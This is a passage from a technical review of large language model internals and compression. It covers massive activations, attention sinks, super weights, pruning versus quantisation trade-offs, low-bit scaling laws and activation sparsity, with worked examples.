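Massive activations are much rarer. In LLaMA-2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream for a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after the second layer, stayed almost constant through the middle of the model and shrank in the last few layers. By Dettmers and colleagues' definition, LLaMA-2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA-2-13B has 25,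 but none of these dimensions holds massive activations.

Setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced LLaMA-2-7B's mean accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, where guessing would score about 40%. When Sun and colleagues instead replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model can't work without these values, but they hold almost no information about the input text and act as constants, like the bias term $b$ in $y=Wx+b$.

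This is a problem for inferring a model's structure from the parts that pruning keeps. A weight that produces one of these constants will have very high saliency but does not help represent any particular fact or rule.

### How a head uses a sink to do nothing

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add for the current token must still attend to some token. If one token's value vector is close to zero, attending to that token makes the head's output small.

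Suppose a head compares a query with 100 tokens. The first token has a score of 8 and the other 99 have a score of 0. The first token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+99}=0.968$$

If the first token's value vector is zero, the head's output is 3.2% of the average value of the other 99 tokens. Deleting the first token leaves those 99 to share all the attention, which makes the output 31 times as large. Many heads that had added almost nothing to the residual stream then write irrelevant text content into it at once.

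Xiao and colleagues discovered attention sinks when they tried to run models on very long texts while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When LLaMA-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised this only to 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that early tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

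The dependence on early tokens varies widely between models. Keeping the first four tokens lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59, a drop in loss of 5.9 nats per token. It lowered Falcon-7B's perplexity from 17.90 to 12.12, a drop of 0.4 nats per token.

Massive activations mark a token as an attention sink. Each attention block first normalises its input vector by dividing it by its root mean square. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token's two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 coordinates are small, the root mean square is about 46, so the two values become 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The first token therefore enters the block as nearly the same vector whatever word it is. Its key is also nearly constant, so every head's queries can align with it. Sun and colleagues observed that attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly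 negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, enough to draw most of the attention.

The value vector need not be exactly zero. Sun and colleagues found that the marked tokens added almost the same vector to every other token's attention output, so the head contributes a near-constant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work that describes the sink as a key bias that absorbs surplus attention and adds nothing to the values. In both accounts, the head's output depends little on the text.

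### From one weight to a sink

Super weights seem to be where many of the massive activations start. A coordinate of an MLP's output is the sum of all the neurons' values, each multiplied by one entry of the down matrix:

$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,a_j$$

If neuron $j$ has an extreme value and $W_{ij}$ is also large, their product can dominate the sum. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), large entries in the gate and up matrices of early layers cause these extreme values.

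Apple, where the super-weight research took place, lists the positions of super weights in nine models. In LLaMA-2-7B the super weight is in row 2533 of the second layer's down matrix, and in LLaMA-2-13B it is in row 4743 of the fourth layer's. These positions match Sun and colleagues' measurements of massive activations, which first appear after the second layer of the 7B model, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and after the fourth layer of the 13B model, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Other models have several super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, which connect just two neurons to the same three coordinates.

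Coordinate 2100 of LLaMA-2-13B also depends on a single weight, this time in a normalisation step. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting this weight in an early layer raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Changing the weight for the same coordinate one layer earlier had no effect.

Removing Llama-7B's super weight sharply raises the probability of common words such as "the" and lowers that of more meaningful words. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm, so size alone is a poor way to find super weights. Yu and colleagues locate them by running one input through the model and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down matrices.

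*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend on the super weights listed for them, but found that removing the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. Gemma may have no super weights, or they may not be its largest weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) suggests that such fragility is widespread. In tests on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, disabling as few as three units could ruin a model, and the same units were critical regardless of the input text. In the 72-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude, which is a loss increase of 46 nats per token. The critical units were mostly in the outer layers, especially the down-projection matrices. Mixture-of-experts models also have a few critical experts, which *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*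 calls super experts. Methods that remove half the experts without losing coverage presumably keep these.

Losing a super weight probably doesn't explain why ordinary pruning fails. A super weight's input is extreme, so its Wanda score should be among the highest in its row. Magnitude pruning should usually keep it too, because it is much larger than most weights. Zeroing LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations makes its perplexity too large to compute, whereas removing 70% of its weights with Wanda raises perplexity to 69.91, so the massive activations must have survived in some form. At that sparsity, the damage comes from deleting billions of individually unremarkable weights.

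### The low-rank explanation of pruning damage

Zhang and Papyan (2025), in *Low-Rank is Required for Pruning LLMs*, argue instead that pruning harms a model because it fails to preserve a low-rank part of the weights, and that this part maintains the attention sinks. A matrix has low rank if it is the sum of a few products of a column vector and a row vector. The low-rank part can contribute a small amount to every entry of the weight matrix, so a pruning method that scores each weight separately may miss it.

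In *OATS*, an earlier paper, Zhang and Papyan had proposed a compression method that keeps this part explicitly. It replaces each matrix with a sparse one plus a low-rank one:

$$W\approx S+UV^{T}$$

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) used OATS to test the explanation on Phi-3 Medium at 50% compression. In one head of an early layer, the compressed model had the same sinks as the dense model. When they set the low-rank parts of that layer's query, key and value matrices to zero, the sinks disappeared. In a head near the end of the model, pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT removed a sink that OATS preserved.

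They then compared the three compressed models on MMLU, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, all three had similar accuracy. OATS's lead grew with the number of examples, while the SparseGPT model did not improve. Keeping the low-rank part therefore preserved the ability to learn from examples but recovered little or no zero-shot accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release", in which a sink marks all the tokens that come after it. Their model task is to average the numbers that follow a separator. Each number $x_i$ becomes the vector $(x_i,-1)$ and the separator becomes $(0,-s)$. The first attention layer scores two tokens by the dot product of their vectors and works as follows, taking $s=10$:

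1. A number after the separator has a score of 10 with the separator. Its score with another number is $x_ix_k+1$, or 2 if both are 1. With three such numbers in view, including itself, the separator gets 99.9% of the attention.
2. The value matrix turns the separator into $(0,10)$. Adding this to the later numbers changes them from $(x_i,-1)$ to about $(x_i,9)$.
3. The separator and the earlier numbers end up with a second coordinate close to zero. The second attention layer can therefore pick out the later numbers by their large second coordinate and average their first coordinates.

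This sink's value vector carries a label, so it serves a different purpose from the sink that lets a head do nothing. Zhang and colleagues think that both kinds exist, and that the first token absorbs unwanted attention while later sinks divide the text into segments. Solved examples in a prompt are such segments, which would explain why losing these sinks hurts performance most when the prompt contains several examples.

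The theorem starts from a particular set of weights and shows that these produce the average as $s$ grows, so it proves that this mechanism is sufficient for averaging. The paper describes this as a proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but other weights might solve the task without a sink.

The compression test doesn't isolate the cause either. OATS also differs from Wanda and SparseGPT in how it chooses the sparse weights, which may account for some of its lead. A cleaner test would remove the low-rank part throughout the model and measure accuracy with and without examples. Because the three methods scored about the same without examples, lost sinks are unlikely to be the main cause of pruning damage in general. A separate low-rank matrix is also unnecessary if the model can be retrained, since BEST repairs most of the damage at 70% sparsity with ordinary sparse matrices. Zhang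 and Papyan's claim covers only pruning without retraining.

Some sinks seem to indicate that a head is dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) treats strong attention to the start token as evidence of redundancy and prunes the model on that basis. On Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this preserved MMLU accuracy with five examples in the prompt better than structured versions of Wanda and magnitude pruning, although perplexity rose more sharply once more than half the components were gone. Sinks can still be important, because removing a sink while keeping its head makes an otherwise inactive head produce output, whereas removing the whole head changes little. The test also involved start-token sinks, rather than the later sinks that Zhang and colleagues believe separate the examples.

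### Training models without outliers

If a massive activation is only a way of storing a constant, a model with somewhere else to put the constant shouldn't need one. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in every head:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{T}\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{T}\end{bmatrix}$$

The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. A third version, with a learned sink token at the start of each text, performed equally well but still had massive activations. These were small models, and Sun and colleagues left larger ones to future work.

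Xiao and colleagues tried two changes on models with 160 million parameters. One adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. The other starts every training text with the same learned token. The table gives perplexity on long texts, with a cache of 1,024 tokens that includes none, one or four of the initial tokens.

| Attention | None | First | First four |
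|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned token replaced several sinks but made the model more fragile. Removing it raised perplexity to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model. Adding 1 to the denominator also left the model dependent on its initial tokens. The added 1 is equivalent to a token with a fixed score of zero, so a head must push every other score well below zero to output almost nothing. Using an early token as a sink may be easier to learn.

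Other designs remove the requirement that attention weights add up to one. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately, and language models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with it develop no sinks. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 that reduced outliers with gates or with a clipped softmax that can produce exact zeros. That work traced the outliers to heads learning to leave the residual stream unchanged.

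Sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change called V-scale, which weakens the gradient that reaches the value vectors during training. It suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. A head can evidently learn to ignore the text without an extreme value to mark the sink.

The training algorithm may partly explain why outliers appear in particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so that account gives no reason for an outlier to appear in coordinate 2533 rather than across a mixture of many coordinates. But Adam, the usual optimiser, scales the update for each weight separately, which makes training depend on the coordinate system. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that link Adam to sinks and outliers, one of which proposed rotating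 the gradients to stop outliers from forming in single coordinates.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2026 study which found that the rescaling caused by outliers is essential for training. When a vector with one huge value is normalised, all its other values shrink, as in the example of the first token. A model trained without outliers may need another way to control the size of its activations. This would fit the GPT-2 experiment, where the extreme values went away only because the extra keys and values took over their function.

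Models without outliers should be easier to store in few bits, because one extreme value stretches the scale that all the others share. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) lists problems that massive activations cause at low precision, including larger rounding errors and difficulty training with 4-bit numbers. The benefit for pruning is less certain, because Sun and colleagues compared their GPT-2 models on performance and activations, not on how many weights each could lose. More uniform activations would probably help magnitude pruning, which ignores the size of the inputs. Wanda would benefit less, and might even become worse at identifying dispensable weights.

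## Storing weights in fewer bits

Rounding a language model's weights from 16 bits to 4 makes the model nearly four times smaller and usually does little harm. Saving as much memory by pruning would require deleting 81% of the weights, assuming one bit per original weight is used to mark which ones remain, and one-shot pruning ruins a model well before that. Damage from rounding grows quickly below 4 bits, and at 2 bits a model usually needs further training to stay useful.

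### Scales, groups and error compensation

Rounding divides the weights by a shared scale set by the largest weight, so a single outlier makes the grid coarser for all the others. On a 4-bit grid that runs from −7 to 7, the weights 0.7, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 have a scale of 0.1 and become 7, −4, 3 and 1 with no error. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would round to zero.

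Most methods limit this damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives 128 weights as the typical group size. At that size, a 16-bit scale per group adds 0.125 bits per weight, and an outlier can harm at most 127 other weights.

GPTQ, a widely used method from the group behind SparseGPT, also makes the weights compensate for one another's rounding errors. Like SparseGPT, it tries to preserve each matrix's output on calibration text. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, describe the procedure:

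1. Compute $H=XX^T$ from the calibration inputs, then the upper triangular matrix $R$ for which $R^TR=H^{-1}$.
2. Round column $j$ of the weight matrix, which changes $w_j$ to $\hat w_j$.
3. Adjust every later column $k$ to make up for the error:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\frac{w_j-\hat w_j}{R_{jj}}\,R_{jk}$$

4. Move on to the next column and round its adjusted values.

Suppose two inputs always have the same value, both of their weights are 0.4, and the grid has steps of 1. Rounding each weight separately gives 0 and 0, so the pair adds nothing to the output when it should add 0.8 times the input. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and passes the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 times the input. (GPTQ also adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that it has an inverse, which makes the transfer slightly less than complete.)

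### Scaling and rotation

Activation-aware weight quantisation (AWQ) reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. Suppose the last weight in the first group above is 0.14 and its input is 10. With steps of 0.1, the weight rounds to 0.1 and the output is off by 0.4. Doubling the weight gives 0.28, which rounds to 0.3. The input is now 5, so the product is 1.5 instead of 1.4, an error of 0.1. The factor can't be too large, or the enlarged weight would set the scale for the whole group. Dividing the largest inputs also makes the activations easier to round, if they have to fit into few bits.

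Rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^TR=I$, so a layer can use rotated weights and rotated inputs and still give the same output:

$$Wx=(WR^T)(Rx)$$

A 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ½ or −½, turns the weights 7, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 into 3.5, 3.8, 3.1 and 3.6. The scale falls from 1 to 0.54, and the total squared rounding error falls from 0.26 to 0.12. The benefit grows with the length of the vector, because a Hadamard rotation of $n$ coordinates spreads a single outlier across all of them, at $1/\sqrt n$ of its original size in each. The massive activation of 2,557 at LLaMA-2-7B's first token would contribute about 40 to each of 4,096 coordinates.

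QuaRot uses Hadamard rotations of this kind, and SpinQuant learns its rotations. Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, both can build most of the rotations into the weights in advance. But rotation would make pruning harder, because mixing large and small weights leaves fewer close to zero. A model that tolerates coarse rounding may therefore have no small set of weights that accounts for most of its performance.

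### Pruning and rounding at equal size

Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so a normal distribution gives a fair estimate of what each method loses. Suppose the weights have a variance of 1, and pruning deletes the smallest share $p$ of them, those between $-t$ and $t$. With $\varphi$ as the density of the normal distribution, the share of the total squared weight that disappears is

$$\int_{-t}^{t}w^2\varphi(w)\,dw=p-2t\,\varphi(t)$$

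For $p=0.5$, the threshold $t$ is 0.674 and $\varphi(t)$ is 0.318, which gives a loss of 0.071. The table compares this loss with the error of the best evenly spaced grid. All the values are calculated. The pruned models store their remaining weights in 16 bits and need one mask bit per position. Storing the grids' scales adds about 0.1 bits per weight.

| Method | Bits per original weight | Squared weight lost |
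|---|---|---|
| 50% pruned | 9.0 | 7.1% |
| 70% pruned | 5.8 | 22% |
| 90% pruned | 2.6 | 56% |
| 4-bit grid | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 3-bit grid | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| 2-bit grid | 2.0 | 12% |

The 2-bit grid loses about half as much squared weight as pruning to 70% and takes about a third of the storage. Pruning to 70% zeroes weights as large as one standard deviation, while a 4-bit grid moves most weights by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. By the same formula, rounding to 4 bits loses as much squared weight as pruning 28% of the weights, 3 bits as much as pruning 41%, and 2 bits as much as pruning 59%. These equivalences roughly match the levels at which one-shot methods of each kind start to do serious damage, which suggests that similar amounts of error from pruning and rounding do similar harm.

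*Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison but ignored the storage of the mask. At a quarter of the original size, rounding gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels and pruning 5.6, or errors of 1.2% and 28%. Outliers favour pruning because they stretch the rounding grid but don't affect which small weights pruning removes. In weights from 46 PyTorch models and three language models, pruning did better than rounding mainly at 2 or 3 bits and in matrices with many outliers.

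Retraining did not close the gap for OPT-350M, a small language model. Kuzmin and colleagues fine-tuned it for equally long with either rounded weights or gradual magnitude pruning. The dense model's perplexity was 14.8.

| Size as a share of the original | Rounding | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14.8 (8 bits) | 18.0 (50%) |
| 1/4 | 15.3 (4 bits) | 35.4 (75%) |
| 1/8 | 19.9 (2 bits) | 101.4 (87.5%) |

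Part of this gap arises because magnitude is a poor way to choose which weights to remove in language models. BEST, which uses a better score, raised the loss of OPT-125M by 0.46 nats at 90% sparsity, while magnitude pruning raised the loss of OPT-350M by 1.92 nats at 87.5%. BEST's increase is still larger than the 0.30 nats from rounding OPT-350M to 2 bits, although the models and training text differ.

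Squared weight is a crude measure of damage. It doesn't account for the size of each weight's input or for how GPTQ and SparseGPT adjust other weights to compensate for error, and it can't show which abilities a model loses.

### Do heavily trained models lose more?

Two groups found in 2024 that rounding does more harm to models that have trained on more text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and rounded their weights with GPTQ. For a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens and then rounded to $P$ bits, they fitted the rise in loss as

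$$\delta=C\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}$$

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded more than 1,500 checkpoints from the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion weights, and found

$$\delta=0.017\,\frac{D^{0.53}}{N^{0.23}\,P^{5.5}}$$

The two laws give similar estimates of the effect of data. With ten times as many training tokens, the damage is 3.2 times as large under Kumar and colleagues' law and 3.4 times as large under Ouyang and colleagues'. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by about 5 under both.

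More training can make a model worse once its weights are rounded. Extra text lowers the original model's loss by less and less, while the loss added by rounding keeps growing, and past some amount of text the second effect is larger. In Kumar and colleagues' law, each additional bit multiplies that amount by about 5.4. At 8 bits, it is too large to matter in practice. Ouyang and colleagues predicted that 4-bit rounding would raise a 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.2 nats after 4.5 trillion training tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model's loss by the same amount after 17 trillion.

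These predictions look too pessimistic. According to Kumar and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, or 16 trillion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts that rounding its weights to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.41 nats, which would cut the average probability of the right token by a third. But *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that 4-bit rounding barely lowered scores on reasoning tests for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA models, the smaller of which has 8 billion weights and derives from Llama 3. The Pythia checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so the formula is being extrapolated to nearly 80 times as much training data.

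The learning rate explains much of the apparent effect of training data on rounding error. It normally falls towards zero at the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured rounding error throughout the training of public models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the error rose early in training, stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and jumped only when the rate began to fall. They also trained models with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. All ended with similar rounding error.

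In a partial repeat of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, damage again increased with more data under the original schedule. With a constant learning rate and a short final decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and not at all in a 160-million-weight one. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a linear decay on a 30-million-weight model and still saw damage increase with data. The amount of text may therefore have a separate effect, but neither law properly separates it from the effect of the schedule.

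A likely cause is the curvature of the loss, which also determines the saliency of a weight in Optimal Brain Damage. If rounding adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, the quadratic approximation gives an average rise in loss of

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_L)$$

where $H_L$ is the Hessian of the loss and the trace adds up its diagonal. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated this trace during training and found that it stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the rate fell, much like the rounding error. Higher learning rates gave flatter minima and less damage from rounding, sometimes at no cost to the original model's loss. Averaging several checkpoints also helped. After 3-bit rounding, an averaged model beat every version that had gone through a decay. The same curvature should make a model harder to prune,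 though they did not test this.

### Reasoning at 3 and 4 bits

Even rounding weights to 4 bits can reduce accuracy on reasoning tests. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports that AWQ and GPTQ reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 11.31% on average and by up to 32.39%. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a reasoning model called L1 scored significantly lower on maths, science and law-school admission questions after GPTQ rounded its weights to 4 bits. Letting it reason for longer did not restore its original scores.

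Some of the disagreement comes from differences in model size and problem difficulty. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (May 2025), which shares its main title with the January paper, found that rounding lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems by only 7.16% on average but often left models unable to solve any AIME problems. Smaller models lost more accuracy with every method it tested.

Accuracy loss is harder to avoid at 3 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports losses of more than 7% in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, even with groups of 128 weights. Activations need more bits than weights. The models lost no accuracy with 8 bits for both, but with 4 bits for both, FlatQuant was the only method tested that preserved accuracy.

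### Training with rounded weights

Quantisation-aware training lets a model adapt to the grid. The computer keeps a precise copy of each weight for learning but rounds it whenever it runs text through the model. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained this way behaves like a smaller unrounded one. If $P_w$, $P_a$ and $P_{kv}$ are the bits for its weights, its activations and the keys and values in attention, the effective number of weights is

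$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,(1-e^{-P_w/\gamma_w})(1-e^{-P_a/\gamma_a})(1-e^{-P_{kv}/\gamma_{kv}})$$

With their fitted constants, which also include a small shift in each exponent, a model with only its weights in 4 bits keeps 70% of its effective size. Using 4 bits everywhere leaves 19%, and using 8 bits everywhere leaves 83% (arithmetic). If training compute is proportional to the number of bits, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the compute and loses little effective size, but going to 4 reduces effective size by a larger factor than compute. They therefore estimated that 7 to 8 bits use compute best.

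That estimate depends on how finely the scales are set. Kumar and colleagues gave each whole activation matrix one scale, so an outlier could coarsen the grid for every other value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, instead used groups of $G$ values. After 268 training runs, they described the loss added by 4-bit weights and activations as

$$\delta=0.158\,\frac{D^{0.075}\,(\log_2 G)^{0.78}}{N^{0.22}}$$

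For 594 million weights, 100 billion tokens and groups of 128, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.057 nats. In their scaling law, this is equivalent to keeping 71% of the weights, whereas Kumar and colleagues' constants give 23% for 4-bit weights and activations (both percentages are calculated here). With small groups, 4-bit training could therefore be worthwhile on hardware that supports it.

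More training data still increases the damage from 4-bit training, but far less than when rounding comes after training. Ten times as many tokens raised the loss added by 4-bit training by 22% on average. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B trained on 16 trillion tokens, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts an added loss of about 0.05 nats, compared with the 0.41 that Ouyang and colleagues' law gives for rounding afterwards. Both are long extrapolations, since Chen and colleagues checked their formula only up to 973 million weights and 200 billion tokens. The largest source of error was the input to the MLP's last matrix, where outliers widen the gaps between rounding levels. Super weights also act on values at this point. At 100 training tokens per weight, keeping this input at 8 bits made the errors from weights and activations about equal.

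BitNet models are trained with each weight restricted to −1, 0 or 1, times a scale, so a weight takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits. Kumar and colleagues point out that BitNet's designers also changed the architecture, learning rate and weight decay to keep training stable, and that weights tolerate low precision better than activations do. Chen and colleagues note that BitNet models do better than models rounded after training but still do worse than full-precision ones.

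Rounding weights to a ternary grid is partly a form of pruning, since one of the grid's three values is zero. For normally distributed weights, the best ternary grid sets about 46% of them to zero (arithmetic). The other weights keep only their sign and a shared magnitude. A ternary weight matrix could therefore be almost as sparse as a half-pruned one while needing less than a fifth of the storage.

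### Two-bit models compared by size

The number of bits in a model's name can understate its size. Sukthanker and Cameron found that popular "2-bit" versions of Qwen3-1.7B use 2.82 to 3.62 bits per weight because they keep sensitive parts at higher precision. PrismML's Ternary Bonsai model uses 2.15 bits per weight because it stores each ternary weight in 2 bits and also stores scales.

ThinkBit assigns each layer a ternary, 2-bit or 3-bit grid. It estimates a layer's sensitivity from the average squared size of its inputs and of the gradients at its output, then chooses the grids that add the least estimated error within a fixed bit budget. Including the scales, a ternary grid takes 1.71 bits per weight and produces a squared error equal to 18.7% of the total squared weight. The error is 14.6% for ThinkBit's 2-bit grid, which takes 2.125 bits, and 3.8% for a 3-bit grid, which takes 3.125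 bits. A mixture of ternary and 3-bit weights that also averages 2.125 bits has an error of 14.3%, slightly less than using the 2-bit grid throughout. In Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkBit made 75.3% of the weights ternary.

The method then adjusts the scales, and later the rounded weights, so that the model imitates the original. Its 14-billion-parameter model takes 3.74 GB, or about 2 bits per weight, and scores 94.8 on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH. The 29.5 GB original scores 97.5. Pruning Qwen3-8B-Base with BEST to 90% sparsity leaves 2.6 bits per weight, including a one-bit mask, and that model solved only 2.35% of the problems in GSM8K, which are easier. The comparison favours rounding, because Sukthanker and Cameron trained the model to imitate the original and chose between checkpoints on maths problems, whereas BEST used general text. But it is hard to attribute a difference this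 large to the training alone.

Their tests on Qwen3-1.7B also show that multiple-choice scores can stay nearly the same when accuracy on math problems falls. Leaving out the search for better rounded values, the adjustment of the scales, or both kept mean accuracy on seven standard tasks between 53.7% and 54.8%, but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.0% to between 32.1% and 37.0%. Giving every layer 2 bits lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 28.4%.

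### Combining sparsity and quantisation

Sparsity and quantisation both make a model behave like a smaller dense one, and Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, describe them with a single law. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, each compression method $c$ multiplies the number of weights by a factor $\mathrm{eff}(c)$ between 0 and 1:

$$L=\frac{A}{(N\cdot\mathrm{eff}(c))^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

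Rounding only the weights keeps this factor high, but rounding activations as well brings diminishing returns at low precision. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) builds on this law and reports that its own version fits quantisation considerably better than Kumar and colleagues' formula. It also cites a study in which that formula fitted floating-point formats poorly, though Kumar and colleagues found a good fit in their own floating-point runs. Chen and colleagues object that a constant factor makes the damage from rounding independent of the amount of training data, which contradicts their own results.

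The factors can be used to compare sparse models and models with rounded weights at equal storage, when both are compressed during training. In the next table, the figures for sparse models are calculated from the T5 scaling law, and those for models with rounded weights from Kumar and colleagues' weight-only constants.

| Method | Bits per original weight | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sparsity | 9 | 80% |
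| 8-bit weights | 8 | 93% |
| 75% sparsity | 5 | 54% |
| 4-bit weights | 4 | 70% |
| 87.5% sparsity | 3 | 33% |
| 3-bit weights | 3 | 56% |

The two laws come from different kinds of transformer, so small differences mean little, but rounding does better throughout. If the factors for sparsity and rounding multiply, a model with 50% sparsity and 4-bit weights has an effective size of 55%. It takes 3 bits per original weight, including the mask. A dense 3-bit model takes the same memory and has an effective size of 56%. On these figures, adding sparsity to a 4-bit model saves memory but does no better than rounding the weights to 3 bits.

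Pruned models can still tolerate rounding well. Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B-Base with BEST, then applied plain rounding to the surviving weights without further training. Rounding to eight bits made almost no difference. Rounding to four bits raised perplexity by 0.41 at 70% sparsity and by 0.18 at 90%, equivalent to about 0.04 and 0.01 nats of loss. The rise may be smaller at 90% partly because only a tenth of the weights are left to round, since rounding leaves the pruned weights at zero. With four-bit weights and a one-bit mask marking which weights survive, the 70% sparse model takes 2.2 bits per original weight, but its loss is 0.31 nats above the dense model's, nearly all of it from pruning.

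Kuzmin and colleagues found that rounding alone set 13% of the weights in 8-bit image models to exactly zero, and 35% in 4-bit ones. Lightly pruning such models gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy than rounding alone, although their calculation again left out the mask. They also found that fine-tuning after pruning tended to restore the original model's internal representations, whereas quantisation-aware training produced new ones. A model retrained to work at low precision may therefore reveal little about how the original computed its answers.

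## How far activations can be made sparse

Activation sparsity can go much further than pruning, because it skips different weights for each token. *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev et al., 2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to keep 89% of its MLP neurons at zero on an average token, and its loss was only 0.015 nats higher. The pruning method BEST raised LLaMA-2-7B's loss by 0.75 nats at 90% sparsity. Part of the difference comes from training, since Lomeli et al. used about 100 further tokens per weight and BEST used fewer than 0.1. Activation sparsity saves less than pruning, however, because all the weights stay in memory.

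### Exact zeros from ReLU

ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a network with random weights should have about half its neurons at zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found this at the start of training in T5-Base, a small language model. By the end of training, only 2.7% of neurons were active on an average token, or about 83 of the 3,072 in each MLP. The share ranged from 1.1% to 12% across layers.

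Even neurons that are usually zero can be useful. In T5's first MLP, Li and colleagues found that 93.5% of neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the 409,600 tokens sampled, but none stayed at zero on all of them. The least active neuron was active on about four tokens, so pruning any neuron in this layer would remove something that some tokens use.

The sparsity does not seem to require much structure in the training data. When Li and colleagues trained a transformer on images with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suggest that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and show that in a simplified network the first training steps lower the activations. Sparse activity alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task into separate parts.

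### Why newer models have almost no zeros

Most newer models use GELU or Swish (also called SiLU) instead of ReLU. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, describe all three with one formula, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function:

$$f(x)=x\,\sigma(\beta x)$$

The function $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, is Swish when $\beta=1$, is close to GELU when $\beta=1.7$, and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. An input of −1 becomes −0.27 under Swish, −0.16 under GELU and exactly 0 under ReLU. Swish and GELU shrink negative inputs but almost never output exactly zero. In SwiGLU, the network also multiplies the Swish output by a second value, so a neuron with a small gate value can still have a large output.

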